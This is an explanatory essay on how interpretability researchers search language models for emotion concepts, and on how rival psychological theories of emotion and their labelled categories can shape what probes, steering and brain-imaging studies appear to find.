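# Whether contested theories of emotion should guide the search for concepts in language models

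## How researchers search a language model for a concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design how a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text, but they don't specify what it learns. Much of the field is therefore about finding out what a model has learned. Some researchers look for the internal pattern that goes with a particular concept, such as a city, a grammatical category, a false statement or an emotion.

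Take fear. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe a pattern inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic, that goes with the word "afraid" and makes words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely. To find it they put "afraid" on a list of emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and averaged the model's internal numbers over the stories. The same procedure returns a pattern for any word that one cares to put on the list. It therefore leaves open whether the model's computation separates fear from its neighbours, such as nervousness or dread, or whether the separation came in with the list. Psychologists disagree about whether emotions are distinct kinds at all, so no list of them is neutral. (Whether a model feels anything is a different question, and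 the answer to one does not settle the other.)

### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list, and a second component transforms each list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the list after a layer as the list before it plus the results of both components. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation.

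An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property of the text varies. The idea comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language models used to represent single words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though one fixed step separated male words from female ones. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that concepts correspond to directions. Directions also suit the search better than single neurons do, because one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

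The hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, but the days of the week lie on a circle. Results also depend on the test material. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the researcher's definition of the concept, and the texts. A method that looks for directions will return them for emotions even if the model represents emotions in some other shape.

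### The tools

The simplest tool is a difference of averages. A researcher averages the activations on texts about one emotion and subtracts the average over all the emotions studied. The result is an emotion vector:

v_e = mean(activations on texts about e) − mean over all the emotions studied

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, and that texts about fear averaged (4, 1) and texts about joy averaged (0, 3). The overall average is (2, 2). Subtracting this from each gives v_fear = (2, −1) and v_joy = (−2, 1). A new activation's score along the fear direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v_fear, so (5, 1) scores 9 and (1, 3) scores −1. Adding anger to the list, with an average of (5, 2), moves the overall average to (3, 2) and makes v_fear (1, −1), even though neither the model nor the texts about fear have changed.

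A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations. The researcher labels some texts as fearful or not, then trains the probe by adjusting weights w and a constant b to make w·h + b high when the activation h comes from a fearful text and low otherwise. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training. Because this probe is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space.

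A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each of the language model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries are called features. The reconstruction has the form h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where h is the activation, each d is a feature's direction, and nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any one token. One widely used dictionary for a mid-sized Google model has 16,384 features. Training gives each feature a number but no name, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which the feature is most active and proposes a name.

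Researchers use steering to test what a direction does. They add the direction v to the activations h while the model is running and watch how the output changes. The new activations are h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Ablation instead removes a direction or a group of features from the model's activation. To remove a direction u of length one from an activation h, the researcher computes h′ = h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. To remove a group of features, the researcher subtracts their contributions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ and so on. If the model can no longer do something afterwards, that ability depended at least partly on what was removed.

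Principal components are perpendicular axes that summarise a set of vectors, ordered from the one that captures the most variation to the one that captures the least. In the example with only fear and joy, the two vectors lie on a single line, so the first component runs from one emotion to the other and captures all the variation. The calculation uses no labels, but it can summarise only the vectors that researchers give it.

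### Two kinds of search

A researcher can start with a named concept and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it, using methods such as probes and differences of averages. Or the researcher can first break the activations into parts, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then name the parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach "concept-based interpretability" and the second "reverse engineering".

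A search that starts from a concept can find only what someone has thought of and can define well enough to label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the standard routine, in which researchers hypothesize about what a model might plausibly encode and then try to extract exactly that. Suppose a model represented dread before an exam and excitement before a concert as the same thing. A researcher looking for "fear" and "excitement" would find two rather similar directions and have no reason to look further. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural description in human terms. They add that most research has kept to concepts that people readily understand.

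Decomposing first removes the need for the list, but people still choose the training text and name the features. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text had no good features for refusing a harmful request, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts did. In an experiment on BERT, an older language model, people gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Other researchers found convincing descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) see a precedent in topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents, where labels made arbitrary clusters seem meaningful. They also point out that an autoencoder finds one workable set of parts without showing that it is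 the only one.

People can understand the result of a search only if it matches some of their own vocabulary. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines a representation as interpretable when a machine and a specific person can use it to communicate. The concept "intraepithelial" is therefore interpretable to a doctor but not to most patients. Choosing the person, and therefore the vocabulary, is part of the method. Researchers can check that choice by running both kinds of search and looking for conflicts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) formalises one such conflict, in which an unlabelled concept relates the labelled concepts to each other in ways that the existing scheme cannot make consistent.

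### Imposed divisions and the model's own

An imposed division is a grouping that appears in the results because the researcher's labels, texts or analysis put it there. As a working definition, a division is the model's own if the model uses it to compute its output and searches that weren't given the division also find it. Both conditions are necessary. A search that starts with a grouping will usually find it, so that result is weak evidence that the division is the model's own. Activations also carry a great deal of information that doesn't affect the output, so finding a grouping in them doesn't show that the model uses it.

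The labels researchers choose for a concept can affect how accurately a linear probe detects it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied an eight-layer network that had learned only to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without any information about the board. Earlier researchers had probed the network for whether each square was black, white or empty, and linear probes got about 75 per cent right. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose above 99 per cent. They then added the directions found by these probes to the network's activations to flip a disc from one side to the other. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's errors fell from an average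 of 2.7 per position without the intervention to 0.1 with it.

Black and white was a sensible division, and a more flexible, non-linear probe could read it with over 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers could not have learned from that accuracy alone that a simpler scheme was available. However, "mine" and "yours" were also the researchers' labels, so the probe and the steering meet the requirement of use but do not settle the question of recovery. Some of the model's components attend only to every other move, that is, to the moves of one player. This pattern is visible without a probe and is the closest thing to independent support for the "mine" and "yours" labels.

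Lee and colleagues treat whether a representation forms and whether later computation uses it as logically distinct questions, so a division can pass one test and fail the other. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many features they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. Much of what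 the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, replacement had no effect but probes read the count accurately, so a search that relied on probes would have pointed to the wrong layer.

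A steering effect also does not show that the model already made the researcher's distinction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares directions of equal length in two models. In a Llama model, the direction for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended direction scored 0.54, while three comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that even random directions can steer a model effectively if the strength adapts to the context, though they do not track concepts reliably. The same caution applies to the much-studied case of refusal. Joshi and colleagues argue that a probe that predicts refusals shows that refusal is readable at that layer, and that an intervention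 that changes refusals shows that intervening there has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

Recovery is also limited, because a search can only distinguish things that vary separately in its material. If every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays, no analysis of the collection can separate cheerfulness from holidays. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. The model may therefore contain a distinction that searches have not yet found.

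### Where a taxonomy can enter

A taxonomy of emotions, meaning any scheme that divides them into categories or dimensions, can influence a search at five points. It changes the vectors or features at the first two points and the conclusions people draw from them at the other three.

- The word list fixes which emotion vectors exist and, through the overall average, where each of them points.
- The texts bring in whatever else goes with the emotion in them. A direction computed from a limited set of contrasting texts can pick up other factors that occur alongside the target, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. If most of the frightening stories happen at night, some of the fear vector is about darkness.
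- Someone has to select which of an autoencoder's thousands of features count as emotional. Searching their descriptions for emotion words brings the word list back in.
- The yardstick may come from the same psychology as the list. If researchers judge a result by how well it matches human ratings of pleasantness, an arrangement along other lines will look like noise.
- Names come last and tend to stick. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their emotion vectors into clusters by computer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 name them. A cluster called "fear" reads like a finding about fear, even where its members would have supported another name equally well.

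## Three accounts of what emotions are

A student waits outside an exam hall with trembling hands and a racing heart, and keeps rereading the same page of notes. Most English speakers would call her afraid, or at least nervous. Psychologists disagree about what such a word means. Some think it names a distinct state that evolution has built into people. Others think it gives a rough position on two scales, pleasantness and activation. A third group thinks it names the concept her brain uses to make sense of her racing heart.

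### Natural kinds

Much of the argument is about whether fear, anger and other emotions are natural kinds. The members of a natural kind belong together because of what they are like, not merely because grouping them is convenient. This means that studying a few members teaches us about the whole category. Biologists can learn a good deal about wolves in general by examining a few. Aristotelian astronomers grouped everything beyond the orbit of the moon as "superlunary objects", but studying one such object teaches us little about the others. The philosophers Scarantino and Griffiths (2011) give both examples in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, and add that a category can be natural for one purpose and useless for another. "Domestic pet" doesn't help a geneticist but might help someone who studies domestication. A category can also be a natural kind even if people created its members. "Feudal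 economy" can be a natural kind in sociology if such economies have enough in common for sociologists to generalise about them.

In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett distinguishes two things that might make instances of an emotion a single kind. One is a cluster of observable properties, in which case every instance of anger should come with much the same scowl, rise in blood pressure and urge to lash out. The other is a shared cause. A driver who shakes a fist and a colleague who seethes quietly in a meeting would then both be angry because the same mechanism is at work in each, however different they look. Measurements of faces, bodies and reported feelings can test for the cluster, but they are only indirect evidence about a shared cause, which a researcher would have to find in the brain or the mind.

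### Basic-emotion theory

Basic-emotion theorists hold that a few emotions are distinct kinds, each with its own signs, that evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. In the 1960s, the American psychologist Silvan Tomkins took up Darwin's work on emotional expression and proposed nine inborn affects, including interest, fear, shame and "dissmell", a reaction to bad smells. Carroll Izard and Paul Ekman developed the idea. Ekman at first believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant captured the differences among emotions, and that people learned from their culture what facial expressions meant. He gave up both beliefs when he found that certain expressions seemed to be universal.

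Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, uses the word "basic" to make two claims: that there are separate emotions which differ in important ways, and that evolution shaped them. He points out that someone could accept separate emotions and reject the evolutionary story, since experiences that every human shares could also produce universal expressions. He then gives nine characteristics of a basic emotion:

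- a distinctive universal signal, such as a facial expression
- presence in other primates
- a distinctive physiology
- distinctive events that set it off in every culture
- coherence among the responses
- quick onset
- brief duration
- automatic appraisal of the situation
- unbidden occurrence, meaning that people do not choose to have it.

Only three of the nine characteristics separate one emotion from another: the signal, the physiology and the triggering events. The other six separate emotions from moods, attitudes and personality traits.

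Ekman describes each basic emotion as a family whose instances can look different. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with low, drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and tight lips. Ekman calls the features a family shares its theme, and thinks they come from evolution. He attributes the variations to learning, individual biology and the occasion. He also proposes that the boundaries between families are sharp.

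On this account, the student outside the exam hall has appraised a threat, quickly and without deciding to, and her trembling is part of a response that includes a racing heart, a frightened face and an urge to leave. If she keeps her face blank in front of the other students, Ekman would attribute that to display rules, the social conventions about which emotions to show. If she has felt this way for two weeks, she is in an anxious mood, which isn't an emotion by his criteria.

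The lists of basic emotions vary in length. In 1992 Ekman discussed six (anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise) and named five more that might qualify. By 1999 he had fifteen, including relief, amusement and sensory pleasure. One of Izard's questionnaires covered twelve emotions, and his 2007 list had six, including interest but not surprise. Jaak Panksepp, who studied the brains of mammals, listed seven systems, among them seeking, care, lust and play. Andrew Ortony and Terence Turner argued in 1990 that there would be less disagreement if basic emotions existed.

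Scarantino and Griffiths reply that the lists often differ because researchers mean different things by "basic". The word can mean that an emotion evolved and has biological markers, or that it doesn't contain another emotion as a part. It can also describe a concept that children learn early and adults name quickly, as "chair" is more basic than "furniture". Even researchers who mean the same thing have incomplete evidence, but fear and anger appear on nearly every list of evolved emotions. Ekman blames part of the confusion on vocabulary, because many emotion words name variations within a family of emotions. He sees no reason why everyday language should match the families exactly, which is a problem for any search that begins with emotion words.

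The best evidence for the theory comes from faces. In 1992 Ekman considered it robust for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, because people in literate and preliterate cultures agreed on what these expressions signalled and because researchers had also studied the expressions people actually make. The evidence for surprise was weaker, because people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish surprised faces from frightened ones. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching task by Ekman and Friesen in which each participant got a story about one of six emotions and picked the face that went with it. Such a task can show that people distinguish those six emotions, but it cannot reveal any others.

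The main objection is that the parts of an emotion rarely all occur together. In the studies that Barrett reviewed, the links between people's feelings, behaviour and bodily responses ranged from modest to absent, and some were negative. The strongest links were between facial expressions and reported feelings. One study found effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.52 for anger and sadness, and another found 0.73 to 0.74 for amusement and sadness. When researchers looked at the broad properties of valence and intensity instead, the figures rose to between 0.76 and 0.90.

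Defenders of the theory reply that people may mask their responses, that a heartbeat and a facial movement may run on different timescales, and that laboratory films may be too mild to set off the full reaction. Barrett grants that any of these could be right, but considers it equally plausible that researchers haven't found stable clusters because there are none. The replies also make the theory harder to test, because a researcher can explain away any missing response as suppressed.

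### The dimensional account

In 1980 the psychologist James Russell had people sort emotion words into piles by similarity. He used multidimensional scaling to turn their judgements into a map, with similar words close together, and the words fell roughly into a circle. One axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and the other from calm to activated (arousal). Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and calm, and gloom is unpleasant and calm. Russell also compared the circle with people's reports of their current feelings, so his evidence was not only about the meanings of words.

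The circle, which psychologists call a circumplex, predicts how self-reported emotions correlate. If two equally important axes account for all the variation in self-reports, the correlation between two emotions equals the cosine of the angle between them. Emotions 30 degrees apart should correlate at 0.87, emotions at right angles at 0, and opposites at −1. The circle has no boundaries between one emotion and the next.

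Self-reports are the strongest evidence for this account. If sadness and fear were separate basic experiences, a good questionnaire should be able to measure one without also measuring the other. Barrett reports that scales for different negative emotions often correlate so highly that a scale for sadness or fear measures nothing specific to that emotion. This tends to happen even with questionnaires that psychologists designed to separate the emotions. Some early studies found separate groupings, but later work has not consistently confirmed them.

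On this account, the trembling student is in an unpleasant, highly activated state, and "afraid" is a convenient label for states of that kind. But a second student, furious that the university has just moved the exam, is also in an unpleasant, highly activated state. Their friends could tell that one is afraid and the other angry, but pleasantness and activation alone do not distinguish the two emotions.

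Adding a dimension can distinguish the frightened student from the angry one. Albert Mehrabian and Russell used a third dimension, dominance, which measures how far a person feels in control. Suppose that each scale runs from −1 to 1 and that both students score −0.7 for valence and 0.8 for arousal. The distance between them is zero on those two dimensions. If the frightened student scores −0.6 for dominance and the angry one 0.6, the distance becomes 1.2. Lin and colleagues list a later study by Fontaine and colleagues, in which people rated emotion words on 68 properties and the ratings reduced to four dimensions: valence, power, arousal and novelty. But adding dimensions weakens the claim that a couple are enough, and the account gives no rule for when to stop.

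Russell and Barrett instead claim that the two axes describe only one ingredient of an emotional episode. They call this ingredient "core affect", meaning a person's current mix of pleasantness and activation. On their account, the two students share the same core affect but differ in what they take it to be about.

### Constructionism

Barrett built on that answer, arguing in 2006 that people group emotional events into categories that need not match whatever produces the events. In the 2017 version of her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts what is happening in and around the body, using concepts it has formed from past experience. When it uses an emotion concept, the result is an instance of that emotion. The ingredients are signals from inside the body, learned concepts, and agreement within a culture about what those concepts mean. Similarly, wavelengths of light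 vary continuously, but people see bands of red and blue, and cultures divide the spectrum in different places.

For the student, this means that neither the trembling nor the racing heart is fear by itself. She has learned what exams and exam nerves are, and her brain uses those concepts to interpret what her body is doing. If a teacher had persuaded her that a pounding heart means she is ready to perform, the same heartbeat could be part of excitement. If she had woken with a temperature, she might have taken the trembling for flu. The student next to her may sit still, and a third may make jokes. All three can be afraid without sharing any bodily pattern.

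Constructionism and basic-emotion theory also imply different things about measurement. If fear causes the trembling, the racing heart and the wish to leave, the three should rise and fall together. If fear is a combination of such responses, they need not correlate at all. Income, education and occupation make up a person's socioeconomic status in this way, and a sociologist would not throw out the idea on finding a rich person with little schooling. The weak correlations that count against basic-emotion theory are therefore what a constructionist expects. So are the differences between cultures. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* treats "anger", "guilt" and "pride" as folk categories, which people with other histories carve up differently. (Constructionists also point to brain imaging, which has not yielded an agreed signature for each emotion.)

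*Misconceptions about Psychological Construction Theories* (2015) rejects the common criticism that this makes emotion categories arbitrary. The hypothesis is that the instances of an emotion share no essence, but people can have good reasons to group things that share none, as they do with feudal economies. A harder problem is that a theory on which fear can take almost any form needs some finding that would count against it. One such finding would be facial expressions that people reliably make when they have the emotion and that mean the same thing everywhere.

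The two camps still disagree. Van Heijst and colleagues recently suggested that basic-emotion theory explains bodily states while constructionism explains the feelings that arise from them. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, a constructionist response, rejects this division as a misrepresentation of the theory.

### The dispute over faces

In 2019 Barrett and four other scientists reviewed the research on whether people's emotions can be read from their facial movements. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance. But expressions of the same emotion varied a great deal across cultures, situations, and individuals in a single situation. A given expression could also go with several emotions or with none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

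Some researchers answered that the review covered too few emotions. If embarrassment has its own smile and triumph its own posture, poor results for the standard six emotions don't show that expressions carry little information. People also express emotion through more than the face. According to Emotion Researcher's *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, sympathy is easy to recognise from touch and the voice but less so from the face, whereas people can show embarrassment with the eyes, head and face but hardly ever through touch.

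*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives another answer, based on an experiment in North America, Europe and Japan that collected thousands of reactions to 2,185 evocative videos. Participants reported at least 21 distinct varieties of emotional experience. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, although many expressions were subtler in Japan. The researchers could use viewers' expressions to predict very accurately how people felt on average about each video.

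That prediction is about averages, and the experiment also found high variability between individuals. Averaging over many viewers smooths out individual differences, so the combined expressions can show how people tend to feel about a video even when any single face is a poor guide. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that expressions have little in common across cultures, but it does not refute the warning about reading one person's emotion from one face. It also does not support the list of six emotions, since the researchers needed at least 21 categories to describe what people felt.

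### A narrower version of basic emotions

Scarantino and Griffiths find the evidence against the standard theory compelling. They accept that no facial, bodily or neural response corresponds one-to-one with anger or fear, and that the responses are poorly coordinated. They deny that this rules out biologically basic emotions, and propose two changes to the theory.

Their first change is to stop using everyday words for the scientific categories. Working out what English speakers call "fear" is a different project from finding the scientifically useful kinds of emotion. Similarly, zoologists are right to ignore the fact that some cultures do not class large flightless birds with other birds. English speakers use "fear" for both the jolt of suddenly losing one's footing and worry about a pension. The jolt plausibly meets all of Ekman's criteria, including presence in other primates. The worry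 meets few of them, but that is no objection to a theory that was only ever about states like the jolt.

They also drop the demand that every instance share the same properties. A tropical rainforest typically has many species, a closed canopy and poor soil. None of these is essential, but climate and ecological processes tend to bring them together, so ecologists can make useful predictions about rainforests. Philosophers call this kind of category a homeostatic property cluster. Basic fear could be one too, with some mechanism that produces different parts of the cluster in different circumstances. For example, it might make an animal run away or keep still, depending on which suits the danger.

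The student outside the exam hall is certainly afraid in the everyday sense, but whether she has basic fear is then an open question. She has been expecting the exam for weeks, she had to learn that exams matter, and her response might have little in common with that of someone who has slipped on a staircase.

It would count against the revised theory if, for example, instances that showed many of the marks of basic anger had very little in common in the brain. Scarantino and Griffiths claim only that the theory is worth testing in this form, not that the evidence is already conclusive. Their defence gives up one attraction of the original theory, that ordinary emotion words named the basic emotions. On their view, a researcher who starts from a list of such words is studying folk categories.

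### Appraisals

Appraisal theorists hold that emotions follow from how a person evaluates a situation. The student is afraid because she judges that the exam matters, the outcome is uncertain and she may not cope. If she decided instead that the examiner had unfairly changed the syllabus, she would be angry, though the trembling might be the same.

Appraisal theory does not fit neatly into the threefold split because its supporters disagree about what follows an appraisal. Barrett counts some of them, including Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer, as believers in natural kinds because in their models each pattern of appraisals produces a characteristic set of responses. Other models are closer to constructionism because the responses combine in variable ways that may not match any familiar emotion.

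Fontaine and colleagues found four dimensions in emotion words. Two of them, power and novelty, look very much like appraisals, and they separate emotions that valence and arousal don't distinguish. A sceptic can object that this shows only what the words mean. Part of the meaning of "angry" is that someone is to blame, so ratings of the word will reflect blame whether or not blaming causes anger. Some appraisal theorists accept this objection and use appraisals to describe which emotions people feel in which situations, without claiming that appraisals cause them.

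### Twenty-seven categories, or three dimensions

Other researchers have tried to derive the number of emotions from data. Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, collected people's reactions to 2,185 short videos and found 27 varieties of emotional experience. Labels such as "amusement" captured the reports better than valence and arousal did, which favours categories. But the boundaries between categories were fuzzy, contrary to Ekman's proposal. Reports shaded from anxiety into fear, then horror, then disgust, and from calmness through aesthetic appreciation into awe.

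Han and Adolphs, in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, used the same videos and arrived at three dimensions: valence, arousal, and one they called "generalizability". Lin and colleagues, who include both Han and Adolphs, attribute the difference between 27 and three to choices the researchers made.

| | Cowen and Keltner | Han and Adolphs |
|---|---|---|
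| What participants did | Chose among 34 emotion categories | Gave ratings on 28 scales |
| Which dimensions the researchers kept | Those that were statistically reliable | Those that explained most of the variation and held up in new data |
| Result for the videos | 27 | 3 |

The number of dimensions a study finds depends largely on its rule for keeping them. A difference between awe and admiration might account for only half a per cent of the variation in people's answers, yet still be reliable with enough participants. A researcher who counts reliable distinctions will keep it, while one who wants the fewest dimensions that reproduce most of the answers will drop it. Lin and colleagues defend both rules, and suggest that the 27 dimensions reflect the concepts people can reliably tell apart, while the three describe most of the variation in what people felt.

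The 34 categories are a more serious worry. Cowen and Keltner took them from the taxonomies of prominent theorists, used them as the basis for keywords to find the videos, and then offered them to participants as the possible answers. Barrett and colleagues object that the analysis also favoured these categories, because it measured how well the answers fitted them instead of looking for underlying structure. Cowen and Keltner report that the result held across several methods of self-report. The later experiment in three regions also found that specific categories, at least 21 of them, described people's experience best, but it too used 2,185 videos, so the doubt about how the videos were chosen remains. Han and Adolphs made choices as well. Anyone who judged dimensions by how much variation they explain would probably see two or three axes as the natural answer.

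### What to look for in any system

Suppose a researcher measures heart rate, facial movement and behaviour in several hundred students, some waiting for an exam and some in the middle of an argument. The three accounts predict different results, and the same reasoning applies to any system in which one can measure many things at once.

If basic-emotion theory is right, the measurements should form separate clusters, with few students in between. Several kinds of measurement should place each student in the same cluster. There should be fewer clusters than emotion words, because some words, such as "irritation" and "fury," name emotions in the same family. The clusters would be looser on Scarantino and Griffiths's version, and many students who call themselves afraid would fall outside the fear cluster.

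A dimensional theorist would expect a few continuous axes to reproduce most of the similarities among the students, with people spread all along them. If the label "afraid" still helps predict what a student will do after valence and arousal are taken into account, two axes are not enough.

On the constructionist view, the frightened students' scores would be scattered and would overlap with those of the angry students. A researcher could see what the frightened students had in common only by also knowing the situation and the concepts they were using, and a change of context could move a student from one category to another while her heart rate stayed the same. The researcher could still average the frightened students' scores and call the result "fear", however little the scores resembled one another. For example, if one frightened student scores (4, 0) on two measures and another scores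 (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), which describes neither of them.

The same data can contain both clusters and axes. Lin and colleagues point out that neighbouring points in a continuous space can form a cluster, and that a tree of clusters may describe the relationships as well as a map does. Finding a cluster of frightened students therefore doesn't refute the dimensional account, nor does finding a valence axis refute the basic-emotions account. To choose between them, a researcher has to fit both descriptions to the same measurements and test which better predicts the measurements of students left out of the fitting.

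## How emotion categories shaped findings in brain research

Neuroscientists have used brain scans to look for emotions since the early 1990s, and they too usually start from a list of them. Their main tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and records a number for each. A scan is therefore a long series of numbers, much like an activation, and researchers can train a classifier on scans as they would train a probe. They can also group the scans without labels and check whether the groups match the emotions on the list. Teams that tried both methods on the same data got different answers from each.

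### Recognising emotions from brain activity

Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, scanned ten actors who could enter an emotional state on cue. Each actor wrote scenarios for 18 words covering nine emotions: anger, disgust, envy, fear, happiness, lust, pride, sadness and shame. In the scanner, each word appeared six times, and the actor had nine seconds to enter that emotional state. The researchers trained a classifier on four of the six presentations and used it to rank the nine emotions by likelihood for the other two. A score of 1 means the correct emotion always ranked first, and 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.84, which corresponds to an average rank between second and third for the correct emotion. A classifier trained on nine actors and tested on the tenth scored about 0.70.

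The classifier also worked on new material. After training on the words alone, it ranked disgust first 60 per cent of the time when the actors looked at disgusting pictures. Imagining something disgusting and looking at it therefore involved some similar brain activity.

To find out what set the emotions apart, the researchers reduced the brain activity to a few underlying factors. One closely matched the actors' ratings of pleasantness, with a correlation of 0.96. Others seemed to reflect arousal, lust and whether the emotion involved another person. Another tracked the length of the word on the screen. The classifier didn't need word length, since it was just as accurate without the visual areas at the back of the brain, but this factor shows how easily a property of the materials can end up among the results. The choice of emotions also affected the results. Kassam and colleagues point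 out that happiness and pride looked alike partly because they were the only two positive emotions in the experiment.

Ten actors in one laboratory are a narrow sample, but Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) pooled 148 studies with 2,159 participants in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*. They built a statistical model of where brain activity tends to occur in fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness, using the locations each study reported. They then used the model to predict which emotion each study was about, fitting it without that study each time. The model was right 66 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent by chance. Accuracy ranged from 43 per cent for anger to 86 per cent for fear. The model seldom predicted anger, but when it did, it was right 89 per cent of the time.

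A model could score well by detecting whether a study used pictures or memories, rather than which emotion it induced. About 90 per cent of the fear studies used visual images, compared with half of the sadness studies, which relied more on memories. After the researchers controlled for how each study had induced the emotion, average accuracy fell only to 61 per cent. Predicting the emotion from the type of stimulus alone gave 32 per cent. The choice of statistical model made a much bigger difference. Two more standard classifiers were only 33 and 35 per cent accurate on the same data.

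### Regions and patterns

These findings do not show that fear or anger has its own brain region. An earlier review by Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012) found little evidence of regions that were consistently active in one emotion and specific to it. *The embodied brain* summarises the review as finding that every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. This includes the amygdala, which many researchers had linked to fear.

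The two findings are compatible, because a brain region can be involved in several emotions while the pattern of activity across regions still identifies one of them. Kassam and colleagues argue that older methods, which looked for one region at a time, could not detect patterns spread across the brain.

Celeghin, Diano and colleagues (2017), in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, go further in defending basic emotions. They point out that reviews with similar data had reached opposite conclusions. One team compared the emotions in pairs and found a distinct pattern for each. Lindquist and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of the others, much as one computes an emotion vector, and concluded that no region was specific to one emotion. Celeghin and colleagues reply that a region can function differently depending on which other regions are active, so a shared region is not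 evidence against basic emotions.

That is a fair reply, but it leaves basic-emotion theory without one of its clearest predictions. Distinct patterns across the whole brain can't replace that prediction, because constructionists can accept them too. Wager and colleagues read their patterns as evidence against basic-emotion theory, but they don't think the dimensional account does any better. In the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, the pattern for anger resembled the one for fear, while the pattern for happiness resembled those for disgust and sadness. They largely failed to tell positive from negative emotions, although this difference, called valence, had been the largest factor in the actors' brains. Studies that start from similar lists of emotions can therefore lead to different conclusions about what the labels correspond to in the brain.

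### Three kinds of data, with and without labels

A classifier can only show how well the data support the labels it was given. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) therefore analysed three datasets twice. They first trained a classifier with emotion labels, then analysed the data without labels, mostly using a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping clouds of points. They chose the number of clouds using a statistical criterion that balances good fit against complexity.

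| Data | Labels | Accuracy with labels | Chance | Clusters without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people | Fear, happiness, sadness | 46% | 33% | One in eight people, two in six, three in two |
| Heart measurements from 46 people | Each person's three most frequent emotion words | 47% | Varied by person | Three to eight per person |
| Ratings of 908 video clips | Nine emotion categories | 47% | 11% | Three |

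In all three cases the classifier beat chance, and in all three the clusters failed to match the labels consistently.

The brain scans came from people who listened to short scenarios and imagined themselves in them. Some scenarios were deliberately atypical, such as unpleasant kinds of happiness. For half the participants, the scans formed a single cluster. For the rest, each cluster mixed fear, happiness and sadness. The clusters didn't follow valence or arousal either.

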